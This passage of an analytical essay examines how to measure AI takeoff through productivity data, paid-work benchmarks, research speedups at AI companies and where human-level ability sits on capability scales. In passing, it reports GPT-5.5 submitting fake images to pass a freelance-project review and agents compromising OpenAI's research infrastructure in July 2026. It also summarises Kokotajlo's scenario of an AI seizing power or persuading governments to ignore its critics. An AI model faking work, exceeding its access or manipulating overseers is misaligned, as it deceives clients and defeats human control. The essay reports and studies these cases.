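The actual gain may be much smaller. If the accountant spends an hour checking the AI's work on each report, a report takes two hours and her output rises only fivefold. If she doesn't need to check the work but clients want only twice as many reports, output doubles and the firm needs 80% fewer hours of accounting.

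Under the formula, the maximum also rises faster as AI takes over more of the working time. Going from 50% to 60% raises it from 2× to 2.5×, whereas going from 80% to 90% raises it from 5× to 10×. If AI took over work at a steady pace, output would rise slowly for years and then surge as AI took over the last human tasks.

### Slow adoption and output per hour

That surge has not happened in the US economy. Output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised the figure to 2.4% in December. Growth averaged 1.5% a year over the previous business cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019, and has averaged 2.2% a year since 1947, so the latest rate is higher than in the previous cycle but close to the long-run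 average.

AI adoption is much further along than its measured effect on productivity. Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, summarises an international survey in which 78% of firms reported using AI. Executives estimated that it had added 0.2 percentage points to yearly productivity growth over the past three years and expected it to add 0.6 points over the next three. If these guesses are roughly right, the Bureau's revision alone was larger than AI's whole contribution so far. Output per hour also changes with the business cycle and with who is working, so an effect of that size would be hard to pick out.

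### Tests built from paid work

Evaluators can avoid waiting for adoption by giving AI real jobs and checking whether a customer would accept the results. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 freelance projects such as 3D models, architectural designs and videos. The freelancers who supplied the projects took a median of 11.5 hours to complete them. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

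Part of that rise came from a better set-up. In the newer tests, a second agent played a demanding client and sent unsatisfactory work back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, against $50 for the other new models. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $930, while the average project was worth about $600, so an agent can pass a test of paid work and still cost more than the work is worth.

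Human review makes the index expensive to run, but AI reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect the fakes only by opening the model. According to the same article, a project's length was not a good guide to its difficulty for AI, unlike in METR's software tasks.

OpenAI's GDPval covers professional tasks in fields chosen by their share of the economy. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports GDPval results on its leaderboard as Elo ratings, which do not show the share of paid work that AI can do. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider GDPval's choice of fields a mistake because they expect AI's impact to concentrate where the most expensive models are worth paying for.

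*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a benchmark on which the best score at launch was 12%. The benchmark covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This selection makes sense for forecasting the revenue of AI companies. It is less suitable for measuring takeoff as Davidson does, by the share of all cognitive tasks AI can perform, because the omitted industries contain many of those tasks.

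Other tests leave out most work too. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks in US occupations, or about 5%. Mercor recruits experts to train and test AI, so it has a commercial interest in the shortage of tests, but the count still gives a sense of how much work goes untested.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on Epoch AI's own office tasks, including graphic design and research planning. The two leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average, so someone would still have to find and fix the failures.

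The evidence on whether such tests measure anything different from ordinary benchmarks depends on the method used. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined GDPval and three other economic benchmarks alongside eight academic and technical ones. In a structural test, Zhu found no separate ability behind the economic scores. Zhu then predicted each economic benchmark's scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Predictions based on three underlying abilities were slightly more accurate than those based on a single overall score, but the reverse was true with another family of statistical methods.

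The single score already explained 77% of the variation in the hidden results, so these benchmarks add fairly little to a general index for comparing models. Neither test used actual sales or productivity, so a benchmark could pass both and still predict AI's effect on the economy poorly.

### Could the decisive point come before growth?

The most serious objection to economic measures is that they may react too late. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks forecasts should focus on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argues that this point and faster economic growth may require different AI abilities and may follow those abilities after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together therefore has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match.

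He gives several reasons why growth might come second. To replace workers throughout the economy, AI has to cost less than they do, but a system that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth running to advise a political faction. Growth may also require new factories and years of product testing, while power can be seized quickly, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A dangerous AI might not need to seize power openly if it could persuade governments to ignore the people warning about it. Rival states could also keep their best systems secret and off the market.

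Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output did not clearly pick up until around 1850. He admits that the analogy is far from perfect. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett added that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly reorganisation, which can reduce output at first.

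The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects the opposite order, with AI having visible economic effects before it could transform the world, because companies would have strong reasons to sell weaker versions while they worked on better ones. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. In a later comment, Kokotajlo reports Christiano's argument that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so firms could deploy them and speed up growth months or years before much better versions existed. Kokotajlo found the argument helpful but did not change his mind.

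The evidence from 2026 gives each of them some support. AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars from systems that still fail most freelance projects, so weaker AI does reach the market first. But Kokotajlo has in mind world growth of at least 9% a year, and US productivity growth is still close to its long-run average despite widespread use of AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue is a hundredth of the $5 trillion a year that Davidson gave as an example of a significant effect on the world. AI-driven growth of 9% would be strong evidence that takeoff was under way, but ordinary growth is much weaker evidence against it, because regulation, slow adoption or a few remaining human tasks could hold output down while AI's abilities kept rising.

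## Measuring takeoff by research output

Economic growth may pick up only late in a takeoff, but research could speed up early. In many accounts of takeoff, AI helps researchers build better AI, which helps them more, a loop called recursive self-improvement. If takeoff starts this way, the pace of work inside a few AI companies will change first, perhaps long before wages or sales do.

Research has no standard unit, and companies publish figures for different stages of it. Some figures measure inputs, such as staff, AI agents and computing power. Others measure activity, such as code changes and experiments, or results, such as a better model or a proof of a theorem. In the same month, a company could truthfully announce ten times the input, three times the activity and no change in results.

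### Inputs, activity and results at OpenAI

Emberson found that one input to OpenAI's research, its researchers' use of coding agents, was recently doubling about every month. By October, the agents were running for several times as many hours as the staff worked.

In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster, and that active experimenters ran more experiments each, on average, in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. The rise in experiments coincided with wider use of Codex, the company's coding agent. But OpenAI also had much more computing power than before, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

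*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that in the November report's charts, agent use had risen about tenfold since July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's finding that AI roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, because OpenAI's models are nearly as good and should have had a similar effect. But experiments per researcher could also have levelled off because all the chips are in use, or because researchers are running larger or better-chosen experiments.

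Lines of code are even harder to interpret, since a program that does the same job in twice as many lines is no more useful. OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. Instead of counting lines, Epoch AI asked three frontier models to estimate the time needed for each of about 7,500 code changes, and used the median estimate. This gives less credit for padding, but it still measures effort, and a change that would have taken an engineer a week may not have been worth making.

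OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these figures. It described code volume as easy to collect but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how it relates to research progress. Yet in its November report, OpenAI lists lines of code and experiments as "outputs" next to its in-house version of the ECI, which is the only one of the three that measures a result.

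One of OpenAI's more informative indicators was the number of requests for technical help that researchers posted in one of the main internal channels. That number fell, and as far as the company knows, the requests had not moved to another channel staffed by people. One team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. Agents seem to have removed a delay in getting technical help, although the number of posts does not show how much time they saved.

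OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. That share probably understates the agents' influence on planning, since a decision about what to work on takes far fewer words than the resulting code. In interviews that The Rundown AI describes, researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

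Results have risen much less dramatically than agent use. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137. That trend would reach about 167 in November 2026. The actual record was 174, about half a year ahead, though scores can shift between versions of the index. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, a 7-point lead would make the horizon about 2.6 times as long, so the lead is larger than it may look next to a tenfold rise in agent use. Results also lag behind research, since a model released in November depends on work done months earlier.

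Even a clear speedup in results doesn't show that AI research agents caused it. METR (2026) notes that measuring AI's share also requires estimating what else contributed. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist suggests that reasoning training explains Anthropic's recent acceleration. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it.

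### METR's trials with developers

Company figures cannot show what the same people would have achieved without AI, but a randomised trial can estimate this, at least for programming. From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and it decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The tools tested are now far out of date.

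METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

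Some developers refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. This can greatly distort the results. For example, if a developer has eight tasks that take five hours with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours without it and two hours with it, AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the measured saving is zero.

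METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the new data suggest recent models speed developers up materially. That is reasonable as a judgement about the effect's direction, but the trial gives little idea of its size. METR has considered paying more for shorter, more intensive trials. It has also considered giving every developer the same task, as it did in its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. A set task stops developers from choosing what to submit, but the result then applies only to that task.

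Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure how fast people program, which is only part of research. People also take on different work when they have AI, so the hours they save may not match the value they add. And if a few researchers produce most of the important ideas, an average across developers could miss a large gain among those few.

### How much is a theorem worth?

Results in a narrow contest can have a natural unit. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible, so each record can be measured as the factor by which it cuts training time. METR (2026) found that four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credited an AI agent alongside a person, and considered the agents' contributions relatively shallow. METR warns that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort, and that people tend to report successes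 but not failures.

Mathematical research has no common unit of output, as AI's results in 2026 illustrate. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026). In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). In November an OpenAI proof established that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows as n^2.25, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers,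 was found with AI and appeared the same month.

A simple count gives each of these one point, the same as a lemma (a minor result that helps to prove a larger one). Weighting results by fame fixes this problem but creates another. In the table, an imaginary AI system proves about 50% more lemmas every year and settles one famous conjecture in year 4. The last column counts the conjecture as 1,000 lemmas.

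| Year | Lemmas | Famous conjectures | Simple count | Weighted by fame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 135 | 1 | 136 | 1,135 |
| 5 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The famous proof hardly affects the simple count, but in the last column, output rises almost 13-fold in year 4 and then falls by 82%, although the system kept improving at the same pace. As with all-or-nothing scoring on a benchmark, the system gets full credit when it finds the proof and none a year earlier, when it was nearly able to find it.

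Even the simple count requires awkward decisions. Anthropic published its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so one discovery could count once or several times. The refutation also removed the support for many earlier results that had assumed the hypothesis, and anyone counting carefully would have to give those less weight. Published results may also be withdrawn or revised. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results on October 6, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

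The matrix exponent at least gives a numerical measure of progress. Decades of work had brought it down from 3 to about 2.37, and AI brought it to 2.25, so AI contributed about 16% of the total reduction. But that percentage doesn't measure how hard the last step was. The November proof also established that no method can get below 2.25, so a chart of the exponent will stay flat from now on, however good AI becomes.

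Open problems also have a floor effect. A problem is still open because the people who tried it failed, so a system somewhat below the best mathematicians may solve almost none, while one slightly above them may solve many in a short time. The count of solved problems can therefore rise sharply near human level even if ability rises steadily. Neglected problems weaken the effect, since AI can solve some of them without outperforming anyone. A panel could choose the problems and their weights in advance, which would stop people from adjusting the weights once they knew what AI had solved, but it would not remove the floor effect.

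### The slowest remaining step

The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how quickly a research project can finish, just as the last hour of work limited the accountant's reports. The table shows a project that needs 100 days, divided among four steps that must happen in order. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Choosing the problem | Coding | Experiments | Checking | Total days | Speedup |
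|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 1× |
| AI makes coding ten times as fast | 10 | 4 | 30 | 20 | 64 | 1.6× |
| AI makes checking ten times as fast | 10 | 4 | 30 | 2 | 46 | 2.2× |
| AI makes choosing ten times as fast | 1 | 4 | 30 | 2 | 37 | 2.7× |
| AI makes experiments ten times as fast | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 10× |

After three of the four changes, AI has sped up the work that took 70 of the original 100 days, but the project is less than three times as fast. The last change then nearly quadruples its speed. If choosing the problem had been the last step to improve, that change would have raised the speedup from about 5× to 10×. Until the last step speeds up, activity can grow much faster than output, because a researcher who codes ten times as fast can write far more code while waiting for experiments.

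Real companies seem to be in the early rows. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If Claude had removed all the human time from those tasks and changed nothing else, the work would have gone at most 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic's progress is closer to twice as fast, so if both figures are right, AI also sped up work it didn't lead, or something besides AI contributed.

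Others expect research to speed up gradually, because removing one bottleneck exposes another. If every project in the table also needed five days of security review, the review would barely matter when a project takes 105 days, but it would limit the final speedup to 7×. OpenAI hit such a bottleneck in July 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

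Computing power may be the hardest limit to remove, and OpenAI expects that it could matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Some ideas can be shown to work only in a very large training run, and a company can afford few of those, however many ideas its agents produce. If experiments in the table always took 30 days, no amount of AI labour could make the project more than 3.3 times as fast. AI could still help by designing better experiments, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. Mathematics is a poor guide here because a computer can check a formal proof cheaply, while testing a new training method may cost millions of dollars.

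Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Both sides can accept the arithmetic in the table but disagree about whether some essential step will remain hard to automate for long, and whether AI will take over the last steps all at once or gradually. Figures on how researchers' time and computing power are divided among the steps would help settle both questions.

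## Placing human level on the axis

Takeoff begins when AI reaches roughly human ability, so timing it requires marking human level on the axis. But people's abilities differ enormously, and the mark's position depends on whether it represents an ordinary adult, a professional, the best expert alive or a company of thousands. If AI crosses this range in a month, the choice hardly matters. If it takes ten years, two people can look at the same curve and disagree about whether takeoff has begun. A forum discussion, *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum*, notes that the width of the range also determines how much time people have between AI able to affect the economy and AI able to threaten humanity.

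### A narrow band or a wide one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* that the range of human intelligence is tiny. He drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end, and left a long stretch to their right for minds beyond any human. The village idiot and Einstein almost touched. He reasoned that all human brains have the same parts, so the two are very close in the space of possible brain designs. If AI moved along this line at a steady pace, it would pass from the dullest person to the cleverest almost at once. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein belonged far to the right.

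*The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, disputes the view that the human range is narrow. It separates how well people perform from how hard it is to build a machine that performs as well. Human performance varies widely. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. In a 1957 study of laboratories, the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

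AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* also rejects the inference that, because human brains are similar, AI will cross the human range quickly. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. A brain-dead person's brain also closely resembles a healthy one, but the step between them would not be small for an engineer. AI Impacts accepts that this argument doesn't show the crossing will be slow either. Harmful mutations would make people differ in ability however hard intelligence is to build, so those differences are little evidence of how fast AI will cross the range.

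### How long AI took to cross the range

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument persuasive but also found the historical record against it very convincing. AI Impacts later dated when AI crossed the range of human performance on several tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
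| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

The dates are less certain than they look. The starting date in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) comes from a chart whose sources nobody could trace. The end date is the year a program's rating passed the best human rating. Using 1997 instead, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would shorten the crossing to 40 years. Early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about when they reached beginner level.

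In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, the evidence that a program had reached beginner level includes a reported rise in IBM's share price after the company demonstrated its program. The end point is also doubtful, because the program Chinook never beat Marion Tinsley, the best player ever, in a match. It won the 1994 title because he withdrew with cancer after six draws.

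Image recognition is an exception in that AI crossed the human range quickly, but the human benchmarks for it are weak. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task casually and scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. A program scored 84.7% in 2012, which beat the median but not the best of the five. The upper benchmark comes from one trained annotator, whose error rate was 5.1%. Few people practise labelling photographs, whereas chess players may train for decades, which partly explains the width of the human range in games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) reports that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level in that video game.

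Recent crossings look much faster. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) found in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that AI has repeatedly gone from well below experts to their level in one to two years. In late 2023, specialists scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best model scored 39%. About a year later, the best models scored higher than the specialists. But these gains cover only the upper part of the human range. Capable non-specialists score about 22% on GPQA's hardest subset, slightly worse than guessing, so the 2023 model had probably passed them already.

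Years are also a poor measure of a range's width, because the time needed to cross it depends on how fast the inputs grow. If the computing power available for chess doubled every two years between 1957 and 2006, it grew about 24-million-fold in 49 years. At 12× a year, the growth in effective compute used as an example earlier, the same increase would take under seven years.

In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. He added that this progress had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

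### The same range on three chess scales

The width of the human range also depends on the scale, even in a game with good records. In the table, the expected scores come from the Elo formula. The errors, which are invented for illustration, are the average advantage a player loses per move, measured in pawns.

| Player | Elo rating | Expected score against the best human | Error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
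| Beginner | 800 | 0.0006% | 1.00 |
| Average player | 1,500 | 0.04% | 0.50 |
| Professional | 2,200 | 2% | 0.20 |
| Best human | 2,882 | 50% | 0.10 |
| Best computer in 2020 | 3,558 | 98% | 0.05 |

The best human is 75% of the way from a beginner to the computer in rating points, about half of the way in expected score and 95% in errors. The computer's rating comes from a separate list, so the comparison with people is rough. A program that improved from beginner to professional would cover two-thirds of the human range in rating, but its expected score against the champion would rise by only 2 percentage points. Someone tracking that score would see almost no change for decades and then a rapid rise. If the score were measured against a beginner instead, most of the rise would come early, because an average player already has an expected score of 98% and all better players fall within the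 last 2 percentage points. The error scale stops at zero, so perfect play would be only 0.1 better than the best human.

### Putting people on AI scales

A refit of the ECI with four abilities also added nine groups of people to the data, from average adults to committees of experts. A single scale did not suit both people and models, because most people do almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles and little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models do the opposite. The one-number version leaves out eight tests that people find easy, which favours the models.

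AI crosses human level at different times on the four abilities. In scientific knowledge, every model since 2023 is above every group of people. This partly reflects breadth of recall, since experts score only 43% on one of the chemistry tests, against 81% for the best model. In long practical tasks, the best models reached the level of skilled generalists around August 2026, and the trend would take them past committees of experts by mid-2027. In abstract puzzles, they have probably passed average adults and would reach specialists in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028. In old-fashioned question answering, people lead only because nobody has given those tests to current frontier models.

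These dates are fragile because four of the ten runs of the calculation placed people differently. In those runs, the best models were still below average adults at puzzles but about to overtake every group at practical tasks, where the human levels are based on a few measurements.

METR's human testers have a 50% time horizon of only about 1.5 hours on METR's own tasks. It can be this short even though their working times define the length of most tasks, because failed attempts don't count towards those lengths. If one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up, METR counts it as a four-hour task, although only a third of the people succeeded.

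METR reports that most of the testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, some lacked the expertise a task required, and others were interrupted or got bored. The pay scheme also rewarded guessing quickly or giving up to move on to a more profitable task. METR (2026) says that it left failed attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and that top engineers would be faster. The 1.5-hour figure therefore reflects what hired strangers did under those conditions, and is well below what a motivated specialist could do.

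*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons* measures the longest tasks on which a model still succeeds more often than METR's human testers, instead of using a fixed 50% success rate. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period, and the trend suggests human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. Comparing AI with what people achieve is fairer than comparing it with an arbitrary percentage. But if METR had paid its testers to persist, they would have succeeded more often on long tasks, and the estimated date would be later. The measure also becomes infinite when AI matches people at every task length.

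### When the average crosses human level

A system can be far above people at one task and far below them at another. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. The best of six frontier models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

An average over such different skills can cross human level when nothing notable happens. In the table, zero is human level and a hypothetical AI gains 10 points a year in every skill.

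| Year | Maths | Coding | Planning | Vision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | +10 | -30 | -40 | -10 |
| 2 | +30 | +20 | -20 | -30 | 0 |
| 3 | +40 | +30 | -10 | -20 | +10 |
| 4 | +50 | +40 | 0 | -10 | +20 |
| 5 | +60 | +50 | +10 | 0 | +30 |

The average reaches human level in year 2, but no single skill reaches it that year. The AI was already better than people at maths and coding, and it can't do a job that needs all four skills at human level until year 5. Counting vision twice would move the average's crossing to year 3, even though the AI would be the same. The definition of human level could instead require breadth. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's narrow AI sits below people on a linear scale of intelligence, even where it outperforms them, because it can do only a few things.

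### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Where human level falls on the axis can also depend on how much reliability the measure requires. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as counting objects in a picture or following an instruction exactly. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly, but they answered all four variants correctly on all four tries in an average of 86% of the groups.

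People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, so by that standard the best models are above human level. Both the human and model scores depend on how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only those that at least three out of four people had solved, which raises the human score (it was 80.3% before this and other filtering). They also chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly.

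There is no human score to compare with the 86%, because nobody asked people to answer the same questions 16 times. If a person had a 90.8% chance of being right on each try, and the tries were independent, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Models' mistakes cluster too. GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score of 97.8% would imply about 70% on all 16 tries if they were independent, but it scored 92.4%. So the drop from 97% to 86% is good evidence that models are less dependable than a single try suggests, but it doesn't show that they are less dependable than people.

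The models' weak areas also differed from people's. Before the filtering, people were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on maths and rule-following (76%). The 18 models averaged 83% on the visual questions in the final set and 98% on maths and rule-following. With longer reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on maths and rule-following but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

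### What to state when marking human level

Anyone marking human level on the axis needs to specify whose performance the mark represents. On the puzzle-solving forecasts above, AI passed average adults by August 2026 and would pass top performers in mid-2028. If it went far beyond everyone by the end of 2029, takeoff in that skill would last more than three years measured from the first date and 18 months measured from the second. An organisation's performance would be a higher mark than either, because its members can divide up work and check one another.

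Human level also depends on the help people receive. Margondai and colleagues describe a Microsoft study in which physicians working without search engines or colleagues averaged 20% on very hard diagnostic cases, while an AI system scored 80% or more. The physicians were also generalists, so 20% is a poor estimate of how specialists, or a hospital team with its usual resources, would score.

The date when AI reaches human level can depend on how much time and human help a system is allowed. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, another Google system reached gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit, working from the problems in ordinary language. Medal-level mathematics could therefore be dated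 to 2024, or to 2025 if the system must work under human conditions.

The required success rate can shift the date by a similar amount. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about twelve times its 80% horizon. If horizons double every 3.5 months, a twelvefold gain takes about a year, so AI would reach a given task length at 80% reliability about a year after reaching it at 50%.

Finally, the mark should name the tasks and the time allowed for them. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, Margondai and colleagues report that the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but only half as high with 32 hours. A usable mark might be the date when an AI system can fix 80% of the bugs in a random sample of a company's reports from last year, without help from the company's engineers and for no more than they would cost.

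## Testing whether an apparent jump or slowdown is real

A change in the slope of a capability curve can move the forecast date of human-level AI by years. An index that is 30 points below human level and rises by 15 points a year will reach it in two years, or in one if the slope has doubled. Before anyone relies on the new slope, they need to check whether the AI systems changed or only the way people measured them.

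### Replotting the same results

The easiest check is to plot the results on several scales. In this hypothetical example, an AI gains one unit of ability a year until year 3 and two a year after that. Rank 1 is the weakest model.

| Year | Ability (log-odds) | Test score | Odds of success | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -3 | 5% | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1 | -2 | 12% | 0.14 | 2 |
| 2 | -1 | 27% | 0.37 | 3 |
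| 3 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 7.4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 55 | 6 |

The log-odds show the speedup clearly. The yearly gain in the test score grows to 38 points in year 4 and then drops to 10, which looks like a slowdown. A plot of the odds curves upward from the start, so the speedup is hard to see without a logarithmic axis. The ranks don't show it at all.

Each model beats the one before in all four columns, but only a linear rescaling is sure to preserve a change of slope. A bend that appears on the raw, log-odds and logarithmic scales is hard to attribute to the choice of scale. If it appears on only one of them, anyone who claims the bend is real has to justify using that scale.

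A sharp corner in a trend line survives more rescalings than a gradual bend. If the line's slope doubles overnight, a smooth rescaling stretches the line equally just before and just after that moment, so the slope still doubles there. But a smooth rescaling can also turn a straight line into a gradual bend. With only a few noisy results a year, it is often impossible to tell a corner from a bend. The scale itself can also create a corner where one set of tests replaces another.

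### Changing the tests, the models and the dates

The next check is to recalculate the trend using only tasks that every model attempted. This rules out a change in the mix of tests as the cause, but it usually works for only a short period, because much older models fail all the tasks that are hard enough to challenge this year's models. The check also can't show whether developers trained their models on those tasks.

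Recalculating the trend with one benchmark left out at a time, and then one model family at a time, shows whether a single source produced the apparent change in speed. If a speedup disappears without the maths tests, it was in maths. This check won't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share. A second measure built from different tasks can, but only if its designers did not make the same choices that caused the bias.

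Release timing can also bend the trend. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month, and over a year the company cuts the delay before release from six months to one. Its public models gain 17 points that year instead of 12, even though its research is no faster. More frequent releases also make a lucky record score more likely. If random error in each score is typically about 2 points, the best of eight equally good models will score on average 1.7 points higher than the best of two. Dating models by when their training finished removes the effect of the delay, and fitting the trend to all of a company's main models, not just the record-holders, reduces the effect of luck.

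### A jump, a new slope or a smooth curve

Even a real change in the trend can take several forms. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year and then rises by 26 the next. Each row of the table gives a different explanation for the larger gain.

| What happened | Gain after 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slope rose to 26 points a year | 6.5 | 13 | 26 | 52 |
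| A one-time jump of 12 points, then the old slope | 15.5 | 19 | 26 | 40 |
| A jump of 6 points, then 20 points a year | 11 | 16 | 26 | 46 |
| The slope is rising steadily | 4 | 10 | 26 | 76 |

All four explanations give the same total after one year, but their two-year forecasts range from 40 to 76 points. If there are enough models, the shape of the first year's results can help distinguish the explanations. A more flexible curve nearly always fits past results better, so it is fairer to compare curves by how well they predict results that were not used to fit them. The most recent models are the hardest test, since almost any curve can predict a model from the middle of the series.

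### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares curves in this way on four measures. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index built from several maths benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

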